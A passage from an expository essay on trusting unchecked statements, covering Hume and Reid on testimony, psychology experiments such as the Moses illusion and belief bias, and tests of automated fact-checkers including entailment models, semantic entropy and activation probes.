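Under the cost model, it can be reasonable to accept each step of such a chain unchecked and still check the final result. Suppose again that a wrong result costs €50 and that a check costs 50 cents and catches 80% of errors. Checking a single step saves at most 0.01 × 0.8 × €50, or 40 cents, which is less than the check costs. Checking the final result, at the same price and with the same hit rate, saves about €7.30, because the chance of an error somewhere in the chain is 18%. However, many conclusions cannot be tested directly at low cost.

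### Trust that is earned and trust that comes first

All these calculations need a value for $p$, and a reader who never checks anything has no way to get one. Hume thought that it comes from experience, and that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Belief should therefore depend on the record: a hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones leave doubt, but a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. His reasons for suspicion include witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. He also asks for stronger testimony for more unusual events.

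The main objection is that hardly anyone has made the observations this view requires. Few people, for example, have compared a birth certificate with the birth it records. Much of what people count as confirmation is further testimony, such as a second book that agrees with the first.

A follower of Hume can reply that checking a sample of someone's statements is enough. People often test reports without meaning to, for instance when they walk to a shop that a neighbour said was open. Someone who has tested 200 of the neighbour's statements and found four false can reasonably estimate a 2% chance that the next one is false. This reasoning works well for shop opening hours but is much weaker for Ilse Brandner's birthday, because a good record on opening hours is poor evidence of reliability about birth registers in Graz.

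In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, describes two complementary innate dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others tell us. He called the second the principle of credulity. A teaching page, *T. Reid's argument*, quotes the start of his case against Hume, where he argues that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them. Children would then be the least trusting people, but Reid thought it obvious that they are the most trusting.

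Critics object that the disposition to trust testimony, even if natural, would make people gullible. Diller replies in *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* that people learn exceptions to the rule "accept others' assertions" as they grow up. Reid also has a more ambitious reply. Derek Brookes explains in his introduction to the *Inquiry* that, for Reid, no one can show that perception is reliable without using perception, or prove anything without trusting reason. If people may rely on one faculty without proof, demanding proof that the others are reliable is arbitrary. Reid thought that trusting testimony was like trusting the senses, so demanding proof that testimony is reliable would be arbitrary too.

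But a speaker, unlike an eye, sometimes gains by misleading us. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, consider this the main problem with what other people tell us, since other people are mistaken no more often than we are.

Some later philosophers support Reid's side by arguing that words could not have kept shared meanings unless most statements were true. This is a reason to expect a low $p$ overall, but it doesn't help anyone pick out the false statements.

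In daily life Hume and Reid would believe mostly the same things. They would disagree about a plausible statement from an unknown source on an unfamiliar subject. Hume's principles give the reader no reason to accept it, whereas Reid's let her accept it until she finds a reason not to. Inconspicuous faults are most likely to go unnoticed in these conditions, so Reid's rule carries the greater risk of accepting a false statement. Hume's rule can lead someone to reject a true statement, as in his example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true.

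### Belief by default or constant vigilance

Truth-default theory, from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, describes how people respond to what they're told, whereas Hume and Reid were partly asking what people ought to believe. According to Levine, people presume that others are honest and usually don't consider deception at all until something triggers the thought, such as a motive to lie, a shifty manner, a warning from a third party, an incoherent story, or a clash with known facts. A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, but she needs further evidence to conclude that she has heard a lie. Without it, she usually drifts back to believing.

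Levine thinks this default serves people well because most communication is honest. In *When to believe lies*, he calls assessing every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden". In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) reports that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Truths mistaken for lies correspond to the false alarms in the cost model. Levine recommends trust where honesty is common and being fooled does little damage, and suspicion where deception is widespread or harmful.

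Truth-default theory is about whether speakers are honest, not whether their statements are true. By Levine's definition, a speaker who sincerely gives the wrong birthday is honest. She has no motive to deceive and no guilty manner, so a listener would become suspicious mainly if her statement were incoherent or contradicted something the listener knew. Statements with inconspicuous faults are seldom either, so the theory predicts that people will accept them from honest speakers nearly every time.

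In *ALIED*, Chris Street (2015) objects that the theory explains too much, because its list of triggers is open-ended and anything that leads someone to judge a statement a lie can count as one. In his rival account, people use evidence about the particular statement when they have it, and otherwise make an informed guess from the context rather than relying on a default. The guess is usually "true", but police officers, who expect lies, tend to guess "lie". Street and Kingstone (2016) found that the bias towards belief disappeared when people could say they were unsure.

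Levine can reply that asking participants whether a statement is true already triggers them to consider its honesty. In one study he cites, where nobody raised the question, fewer than 5% of participants mentioned honesty or deception among their thoughts. This reply addresses the evidence about forced guesses better than it addresses the complaint about open-ended triggers. Levine and Street later compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024), and agree that the theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour despite their different mechanisms. On either theory, believing an unchecked statement makes sense where most statements are true.

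Sperber and colleagues object to any default of trust for a different reason. If people examine a claim only when the circumstances call for it, they must already be paying attention to recognise those circumstances. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch one another, mostly without being aware of it, and watch more closely when somebody is behaving oddly.

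They call this attention epistemic vigilance. It covers both the source, who may be incompetent or dishonest, and the content. Checking the content takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the listener thinks that Gil is a doctor. Working out why Gil's age matters reminds the listener that doctors train for many years, so she notices the conflict without a separate search. The listener must then give up either her trust in Lucy or her belief about Gil's job.

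The method takes little effort because it uses only the facts that the sentence brings to mind. It misses any other fact, even one the listener knows well.

One objection to this account is that whole groups seem to hold wild beliefs without any vigilance. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group that does not welcome dissenters, and asks how people come to abandon vigilance when it normally serves them well. Sperber and colleagues can reply that they claim only that the mechanism is imperfect, and that people spend little effort on claims that don't matter to them. This reply could excuse any failure of vigilance, but it becomes testable if researchers decide beforehand which claims matter. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, automatic acceptance disappeared when knowing that a statement was false would have been useful to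 the listener.

### Why intelligence does not remove the problem

A more intelligent reasoner can run better checks with less effort, so more checks are worth running. But no finite reasoner recognizes everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules still don't know the answer.

There are too many possible inferences to try them all, even counting only short ones. A thousand beliefs form about 166 million groups of three, and any of those groups might be contradictory even if every pair of beliefs in it is consistent. A reasoner with ten times as many beliefs has about a thousand times as many groups to check. Learning more therefore gives a reasoner more facts for catching errors, but also makes a complete search less feasible. Sperber and colleagues argue that people, too, can compare a new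 claim with only a very small part of what they know.

A false background belief can prevent a reader from detecting a false statement, however carefully she checks it against her other beliefs. If she believes that Hungary uses the euro, she will find nothing wrong with a clause about when Hungary adopted it. She will also reject true statements that conflict with her error, and good reasoning will make her more confident in rejecting them. To correct the mistake, she needs outside information or a conflicting belief that she trusts more.

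Skill in argument can also make things worse, because better reasoners find better support for what they already think, even when it is false. Sperber and colleagues argue that human reasoning serves mainly to persuade other people and to evaluate their arguments, which would explain why people tend to look for support for their existing views.

Suppose a novice debater, told which side to defend, can find a persuasive argument for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while an expert can do so for 99% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, a claim is 82% likely to be true when the novice argues for it persuasively, but only 55% likely when the expert does. These percentages are invented, but a persuasive argument from a more skilled advocate is weaker evidence whenever skill helps more with false claims than with true ones. The same is true of an argument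 that a person works out alone for a conclusion she already held.

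## Experiments on people who miss errors they could have caught

People often miss errors that contradict facts they already know, although checking takes so little effort that a reasoner who weighs effort against benefits should catch most of them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion, and they call the wider failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

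Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the first experiments on the illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, had them read the questions aloud, and tested whether they knew the facts. On four questions of this type, participants who knew the relevant facts still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson asked instead whether the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%. The second task is closer to truth-checking because participants judge the whole sentence. But the statement also puts the name first, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the errors.

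Erickson and Mattson then varied the name. More people missed the error when the name was closely connected to Noah, such as Abraham or Adam, than when it was remote, and with Nixon the illusion disappeared. People therefore do take some notice of the name. Herre van Oostendorp and Sjaak de Mul, whose later experiments Büttner (2002) reviews in *Moses and the Ark*, confirmed that people miss closely related names more often, and found that those who did catch the error took longer when the names were closely related.

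Putting Moses on the Ark is a conspicuous fault by the definition used so far, at least for anyone who learned the story as a child, because it contradicts common knowledge. Readers who miss half of such faults are unlikely to do better with faults that have no local cue.

### Why people answer "two"

People might notice the wrong name, assume that the questioner meant Noah, and answer accordingly. Lynne Reder and G. W. Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to overlook such slips and others to object to them. If people notice the slip and ignore it, objecting should be the easier task. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) report in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that objecting was harder, with slower answers and more mistakes.

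One weakness of that result is that participants may slip back into their everyday habit of answering the gist, whatever the instructions. Multiple-choice experiments handle this problem better. In one, researchers gave 200 Americans the option "This question can't be answered in this form" with every question, to make clear that objections were welcome. Participants still gave the illusory answer to 52.6% of the faulty questions, and the rate was almost the same when the researchers counted only questions about facts that each participant could recall.

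People seem to take in the wrong word even when they miss the error. The illusion still occurs when they read aloud, and Reder and Kusbit found that participants spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

People might also miss errors because they fail to retrieve the right fact. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts beforehand. For example, someone might read that Clark Kent becomes Superman in a phone booth, and later be asked who he becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made the answers faster and more accurate, but it didn't help participants catch more of the errors.

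In their partial-match explanation, Reder and her colleagues concluded that people retrieve the right memory but compare it only loosely with the question.

1. The words of the question activate concepts in memory, and the activation spreads to related concepts.
2. Activation from "animals", "each kind", "Ark" and "Moses" converges on the stored story of the Ark.
3. If enough activation arrives there, the reader treats the story as a match for the question, without comparing every word.
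4. The reader takes the answer, "two", from the story.

The name "Moses" adds activation because Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water. The name "Nixon" has no such links and uses up part of a limited supply of activation, so the total is more likely to fall short of the threshold.

Eliminating rivals supports an explanation only if the list of rivals is complete, and researchers could set a threshold they can't observe directly to fit almost any error rate. But the account makes a prediction that Kamas and colleagues tested. If matching works on features of meaning, then drawing attention to a feature that Moses and Noah don't share should help people notice the error. They asked some participants "What sea did Moses part?" just before the question about the Ark. Others got either a question that would suit both men, about which religions study the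 story of Moses, or an unrelated question. Across all the items, the illusion rate was 30% after a distinguishing question and 41% to 42% after the other two kinds.

A loose match is useful because people rarely meet the same thing twice in the same form. Kamas and colleagues mention the Russian mnemonist S., who remembered things so exactly that he had trouble recognising faces because they changed with mood and circumstance.

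People who miss an error can also repeat it later. In an unpublished experiment from the same laboratory, participants read questions and later had to name the person or thing that the faulty versions had got wrong. They gave the false term 13.8% of the time after reading the faulty version, 2.7% after the sound version, and 3.3% after a version that named nobody. Knowledge tests given at the end of an experiment may therefore underestimate what participants knew at the start.

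### Louis Armstrong and the survivors

People can miss a wrong name because of a shared surname as well as a similar meaning. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked for the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. Most people accept such questions even though they know Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. This "Armstrong illusion" was as common as the Moses illusion, and names that matched in both ways produced an even more common illusion. In a question about the impeachment of President Andrew Johnson, for example, the wrong name could be Samuel Johnson, who shares only his surname; Theodore Roosevelt, who shares only his rise from vice-president to president when his predecessor was assassinated; or Lyndon Johnson, who shares both.

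Büttner objects that the two Armstrongs are closer in meaning than this suggests. Both were famous Americans, and the surname alone fits a question about the moon landing. Her objection makes it harder to separate the effects of sound and meaning, but people still missed the errors.

In *A case study of anomaly detection* (1993), Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. Many discussed the burial without noticing that survivors are alive. As with the bachelor who has a wife, people can find this error from the meanings of the words, without knowing any history or scripture. Participants missed the error even more often when the question mentioned "surviving dead", although that phrase contradicts itself.

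Barton and Sanford found that extra details made people miss the error more often, but only if the details were relevant to the answer. They argue that readers don't examine individual words closely when the overall situation supplies enough information for an answer. For example, "survivors" fits an air crash so well that readers hardly consider what the word means.

### A believable conclusion can hide a bad argument

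Plausibility also interferes with judgments of validity. In Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), 24 students read short passages that each contained two premises. They were told to assume everything in the passage was true and to say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed.

One pair of premises, slightly reworded, is that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows this is true. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could still hold, but this second conclusion would be false.

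The table shows the share of arguments that participants accepted as valid in the original experiment and in two larger follow-ups, which had 64 and 32 participants.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
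| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. The follow-ups probably measure the size of this effect better. In those, the students were somewhat sensitive to validity, but they still accepted about two thirds of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed.

Psychologists call this belief bias, and it affects invalid arguments more than valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first, selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. The second is that people misunderstand logical necessity and don't realise that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them.

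In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed that participants should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed. Belief bias was again stronger on invalid arguments than on valid ones, but the difference was somewhat smaller than before and fell just short of statistical significance, which gives the second explanation a little support. A misunderstanding of necessity can't fully explain the results, though, because participants also rejected about half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

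The students' comments during or just after reasoning hint at why they made those rejections. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 who explained themselves accepted the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of those 29, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected the argument. This looks like selective neglect of the premises, but people may also invent reasons after deciding. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, which measured how long people inspected the problems, instead supports a model in which belief and logic operate in parallel and people need extra time to resolve conflicts between them.

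A reader who accepts a bad argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes still ends up with a true belief. The mistake does harm when the reader counts the argument as additional evidence for that belief, or reuses the same pattern of reasoning where the answer isn't already known.

### Repeated falsehoods

People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists long assumed that this illusory truth effect did not occur when people knew the facts. Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested that assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Participants read some statements, rated the truth of these and of new ones on a six-point scale, and then took a knowledge test. One false statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements even among people who gave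 the right answer in the test, which in this case was "kilt".

Repetition has a modest effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues covered 51 studies and found an average difference of about half a standard deviation between the truth ratings of repeated and new statements. That figure is for trivia in general, much of it unfamiliar to the participants. In Fazio and colleagues' experiments, repetition moved the average rating by only a fraction of a point, so it made known falsehoods seem less false without necessarily making anyone believe them.

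Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the first, people look for relevant knowledge and go by how easily the statement reads only if they find none. In the second, they sometimes go by ease of reading without looking for relevant knowledge first, and consult their knowledge only when they don't rely on ease. The second model fitted the answers better. Relying on ease is sensible as long as most of what people hear repeatedly is true, but it makes them more likely to believe a falsehood just because it is well written or familiar.

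### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people can't understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment. He took this view from Spinoza and contrasted it with one he attributed to Descartes, that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, rejecting a statement takes an extra step, so people who are interrupted before they take it should be left believing falsehoods.

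Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in 1990 with invented translations of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". The word "true" or "false" followed most statements, and sometimes participants then had to press a button when they heard a tone. This interruption made them more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. In a 1993 study, participants read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red. Those who had to search for digits while reading recommended prison sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. Without the digit search, the false statements made little difference.

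Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov replied in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that people had no reason to remember which of Gilbert's statements were false. Someone who learns that a monishna is not a star still has almost no idea what it is, but someone who learns that a neighbour does not own a television learns something unusual about him. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative if false, interrupting participants no longer made them mistake false statements for true ones.

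Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann raised a different objection in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009). Gilbert's participants knew nothing about monishnas, so they could not check the statements. When people had firm knowledge about a statement, such as "Soft soap is edible", interruption did not have the effect Gilbert predicted. In further experiments, participants saw sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a word was spelled correctly. They were slower to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word when it made the sentence false, even though the truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task. Richter and colleagues concluded that people routinely check what they read against what they know, without intending to.

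This is consistent with the Moses illusion. Soap and food have little in common, so the mismatch is as obvious as Nixon on the Ark. Routine checking, like the vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe, uses only what a sentence brings to mind, and Moses brings to mind much of what Noah does. Gilbert's made-up words are the closer comparison for statements about which the reader knows nothing, such as Ilse Brandner's birthday. But Hasson's result suggests that even there people can withhold belief if they have a reason to.

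### What reduces the errors

A reader who objects to more questions will catch more errors without being better at telling sound questions from faulty ones. Kamas and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, which are objections to sound questions. In the table, the illusion rate is the share of faulty questions that people answered as if nothing was wrong.

| Change | Illusion rate without it | Illusion rate with it | False alarms |
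|---|---|---|---|
| Critical word in capitals in the question | 34% | 25% | rose from 4% to 9% in one experiment and from 4% to 6% in another |
| Looking only for errors, without having to answer | 37% | 38% | rose from 5% to 11% |
| A distinguishing question beforehand | 41–42% | 30% | stayed at 3–4% |

Capital letters made people slightly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, but also more inclined to object to anything in capitals. Only the distinguishing question helped people tell them apart without a clear change in how readily they objected. It is also the least practical aid, because its writer must already know which word is wrong and what the right one is.

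An error's position also affects whether people notice it. Büttner describes experiments by Linda Baker and J. L. Wagner in which participants read that bloodletting relied on rats, when it actually relied on leeches. Participants missed the error more often in a subordinate clause than in the main clause. The false claim about Hungary adopting the euro was also in a subordinate clause, which made it easier to miss.

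Most of these experiments included a general warning, and the illusion persisted. Urging people to be accurate and take their time helps them catch more errors, but in the study by van Jaarsveld and colleagues that Büttner reviews, it also raised the number of false alarms.

Paying people for accuracy helps even less. In a study of 613 students, researchers offered some of them 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. Compared with no incentive, preventing one illusory answer per student, out of 20 faulty questions, cost about €4. The students with the incentive skipped more questions but didn't give more correct answers overall. The cost model predicts more checking when mistakes are expensive, and these students did become more cautious, but they caught few additional errors because they still didn't know which word to check.

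Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a typo or a missing word makes people read more closely. They found no clear evidence that it does, and the typo or missing word seemed to distract people from the error of meaning.

Expertise reduces the illusion. Cantor and Marsh gave graduate students in biology and history questions that contained errors, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they were after gold). Students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined.

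These rates don't measure how often people miss errors in ordinary documents. Researchers choose a wrong word that is close to the right one, and they write the question so that a reader can answer it without using that word. Büttner found that people rate such sentences as noticeably different from sentences in real texts. In many of the experiments, half the questions were faulty and participants had been told to expect faulty ones, whereas readers of a careful reference work meet few errors and expect none. Missing an error can also matter more outside the experiments. Someone who answers "two" hasn't claimed that Moses built the Ark and may lose nothing by missing the error, but a nurse who reads the wrong drug name in a familiar instruction may act on it.

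## Tests of automated checkers on single false statements

Automated checkers don't necessarily miss the same faults as people. In *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) studied three kinds of sentence that people accept too readily, and compared human judgments with the probabilities that language models of the time gave them. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" sounds like advice to take every head injury seriously, but literally means that all of them can be ignored. "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a negative word to govern it, and the "no" here belongs to the clause about the villagers.

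The models' probabilities were more like human judgments on the third illusion, which depends on sentence structure, than on the other two, which depend on meaning. The models didn't necessarily understand the sentences in those two better than people do. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a limited capacity to recognise such subtle information. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to test checkers directly instead of assuming that they fail where people do.

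Every checker has to compare a statement with something, such as a text the user supplies, documents the checker looks up, a language model's other answers, the model's internal state, or what the model learned in training. If that source contains the same falsehood, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Comparing a claim with a text

An entailment model takes a text and a claim and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the text doesn't show whether the claim is true, "neutral". Suppose the claim is that the Danube is the longest river in Europe. The correct label is "contradiction" if the text gives the lengths of the Danube and the longer Volga, but "neutral" if it gives only the Danube's length.

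An entailment model judges whether a claim follows from a given text. If the text states that the Danube is the longest river in Europe, the correct label for that claim is "entailment", so the claim passes even though it is false. For the same reason, a faithful summary of an inaccurate article will pass.

Neutral claims are hard for a checker to handle, because flagging them all rejects true statements that the text doesn't mention, while passing them all lets in invented ones. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful text, has a separate label for sentences that can't be verified without outside knowledge, and a substantial proportion of its sentences received that label. The detection methods it tested still had significant difficulty.

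Long claims cause another problem, because an entailment model outputs "entailment" only if the text supports the whole claim. A text about the Danube's source supports the first half of "The Danube rises in Germany and is the longest river in Europe" but not the second, and a single label for the sentence doesn't show which half is supported. Amemiya and Kano, in *自動ファクトチェックのための事実の分解による含意関係認識*, used a program to split the claim and the text into individual facts and compare those. On their own test set, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by 9.34 percentage points over the model alone. A Japanese model, llm-jp-3, gained 20.67 points.

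Fact-checkers that retrieve evidence usually split texts too. *Constructing a Japanese Claim Decomposition Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Split the text into claims, each a single, self-contained piece of information.
2. Use each claim as a search query to find evidence.
3. Give a verdict on each pair of claim and evidence.

*Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) supplies material for the third step, which is essentially the entailment task again, except that the checker now has to find the text for itself. It can therefore correct the claim about the Danube without being given a table of river lengths, but it depends on what the search returns, so it can't correct Ilse Brandner's birthday if the birth register is not online. If the search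 returns several pages that repeat a popular mistake, the checker will confirm the mistake, and the repetition may make it more confident.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims also loses the connections between them. "Accidents at the landing stage fell by half in April, so the new captain has made the crossing safer" becomes one claim about accidents and another about the captain. Evidence might support both, and the checker would then approve the sentence even though the fault was in the word "so". Splitting can also lose a false presupposition. The improvement that Amemiya and Kano measured is for claims that are lists of separate facts.

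### Sampling several answers

Consistency methods need no documents. They ask a language model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D.

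Simply counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about Brandner's birthday, of which five are 4 March, three are 14 March and two are 4 May. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

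$$H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 \approx 1.03$$

nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different dates would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Ten identical dates give 0, and they give 0 whether the date is right or wrong. (This version uses only counts. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers.)

The grouping can cause false alarms. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. Although these answers hardly disagree, the method put them in different groups and flagged them as unreliable, because the full date entails the year but not vice versa.

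Farquhar and colleagues scored their method, semantic entropy, using AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the answers' wording. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception.

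*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model's preferred answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. In tests on nine sizes of the Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

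If that trend continues in larger models, consistency checks will help less. In an invented example that follows the pattern Tan and colleagues found, a small model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gives varying wrong answers to 20, and repeats the same wrong answer on the other 10. A perfect consistency check discards the 20 and leaves only the repeated errors, which reduces the share of wrong answers from 30% to 12.5%. A larger model might get 85 right, vary on 5 and repeat itself on 10. The same check then reduces the share of wrong answers only from 15% to about 10.5%.

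*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use and describes answers as more trustworthy when the samples agree. This is right on average, because agreement rules out one large class of errors. But the gate cannot catch an error that the samples agree on, and a doctor who reads agreement as confirmation will be least careful with those errors.

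Other consistency methods share the problem. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* measures how common each word of an answer is across the samples, assuming that false content looks unusual beside typical responses. It can therefore miss a widespread misconception, because that is a typical response.

To check a longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had a program break it into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model then gave three new answers to each question, and the program computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim together. If the text gives a date as 4 March and all three new answers give 14 March, the two dates have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is about 0.56. The method could flag a mistake in a document that someone else wrote, provided the model reliably gives the right date. Farquhar and colleagues tested it only on biographies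 written by GPT-4, with 150 claims about 21 people, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect human mistakes.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time might still be in a slightly different internal state from when it gives a right one. To look for such a difference, researchers run many question-and-answer pairs through the model and label each answer as right or wrong. At the last word of each answer, they record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The answers labelled wrong provide the known falsehoods that a detector may need in theory.

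Tan and colleagues compared probes with other methods on four models and two question sets, one on science and one on general trivia. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations. Two of the methods use only the model's output. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other asks the model whether the answer is true.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
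|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The score of 0.46 for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero or close to it. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so the method tends to rate them as more suspicious than these wrong ones. The probes' scores are more informative because the definition does not refer to activations. They show that the model's internal state carries some information about errors it repeats every time, though less than about errors it makes inconsistently.

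On unfamiliar questions, the probes' scores fell by only 2 points for errors that vary but by 6 points for repeated ones. A probe may partly learn features of its training questions, such as which topics the model tends to get wrong, and these may not apply elsewhere. Science and trivia questions are also quite similar, since both ask for short factual answers. Using a probe trained on trivia to check legal contracts would be a much bigger change.

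Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different source. Their classifier averaged 0.687, well behind semantic entropy, while Tan and colleagues found the two about equal on errors that vary. Much of the difference may come from how the classifiers were built. Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler classifier that read only the model's final internal state, while Tan and colleagues used a small neural network and picked whichever layer of the model worked best.

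Adding a second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answers to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores.

Much of the gain may come from using a better second model rather than just a different one. In one comparison, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, but a probe on Llama3.1-70B alone scored 0.874. Two models that learned the same misconception from the same websites would presumably both miss it. Tan and colleagues suggest prevalent misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of self-consistent errors,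 but they did not test this.

### Asking a model whether a claim is true

The simplest checker is a language model that receives a claim and labels it true or false. It will miss any falsehood it learned as fact, and its answers also depend on how strongly it favors one label when it is uncertain.

In 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 235 claims from 11 articles in a linguistics journal and on 235 false counterparts (*On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*). Language models wrote the false claims without using words such as "not", and the researchers reviewed them by hand. For example, one true claim was that all intransitive verbs (verbs without an object) in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with a subject in the absolutive case. Its false counterpart replaced "absolutive" with "ergative", another grammatical case.

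GPT-5.2 rejected 92.3% of the false claims but confirmed only 52.0% of the true ones. In numbers of claims, the results were:

| | Model answered "true" | Model answered "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 235 true claims | 122 | 113 |
| 235 false claims | 18 | 217 |

The model's hit rate was 92.3% and its false-alarm rate was 48%. The hit rate alone overstates the model's ability to detect false claims, because a program that always answered "false" would have a hit rate of 100%. The model answered "false" to 330 of the 470 claims, when only 235 were false.

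A crude calculation can separate knowledge from habit. Suppose the model can judge a share $k$ of the claims correctly and, on the rest, answers "false" with probability $g$ whatever the truth is. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = k + (1-k)g, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = (1-k)g.$$

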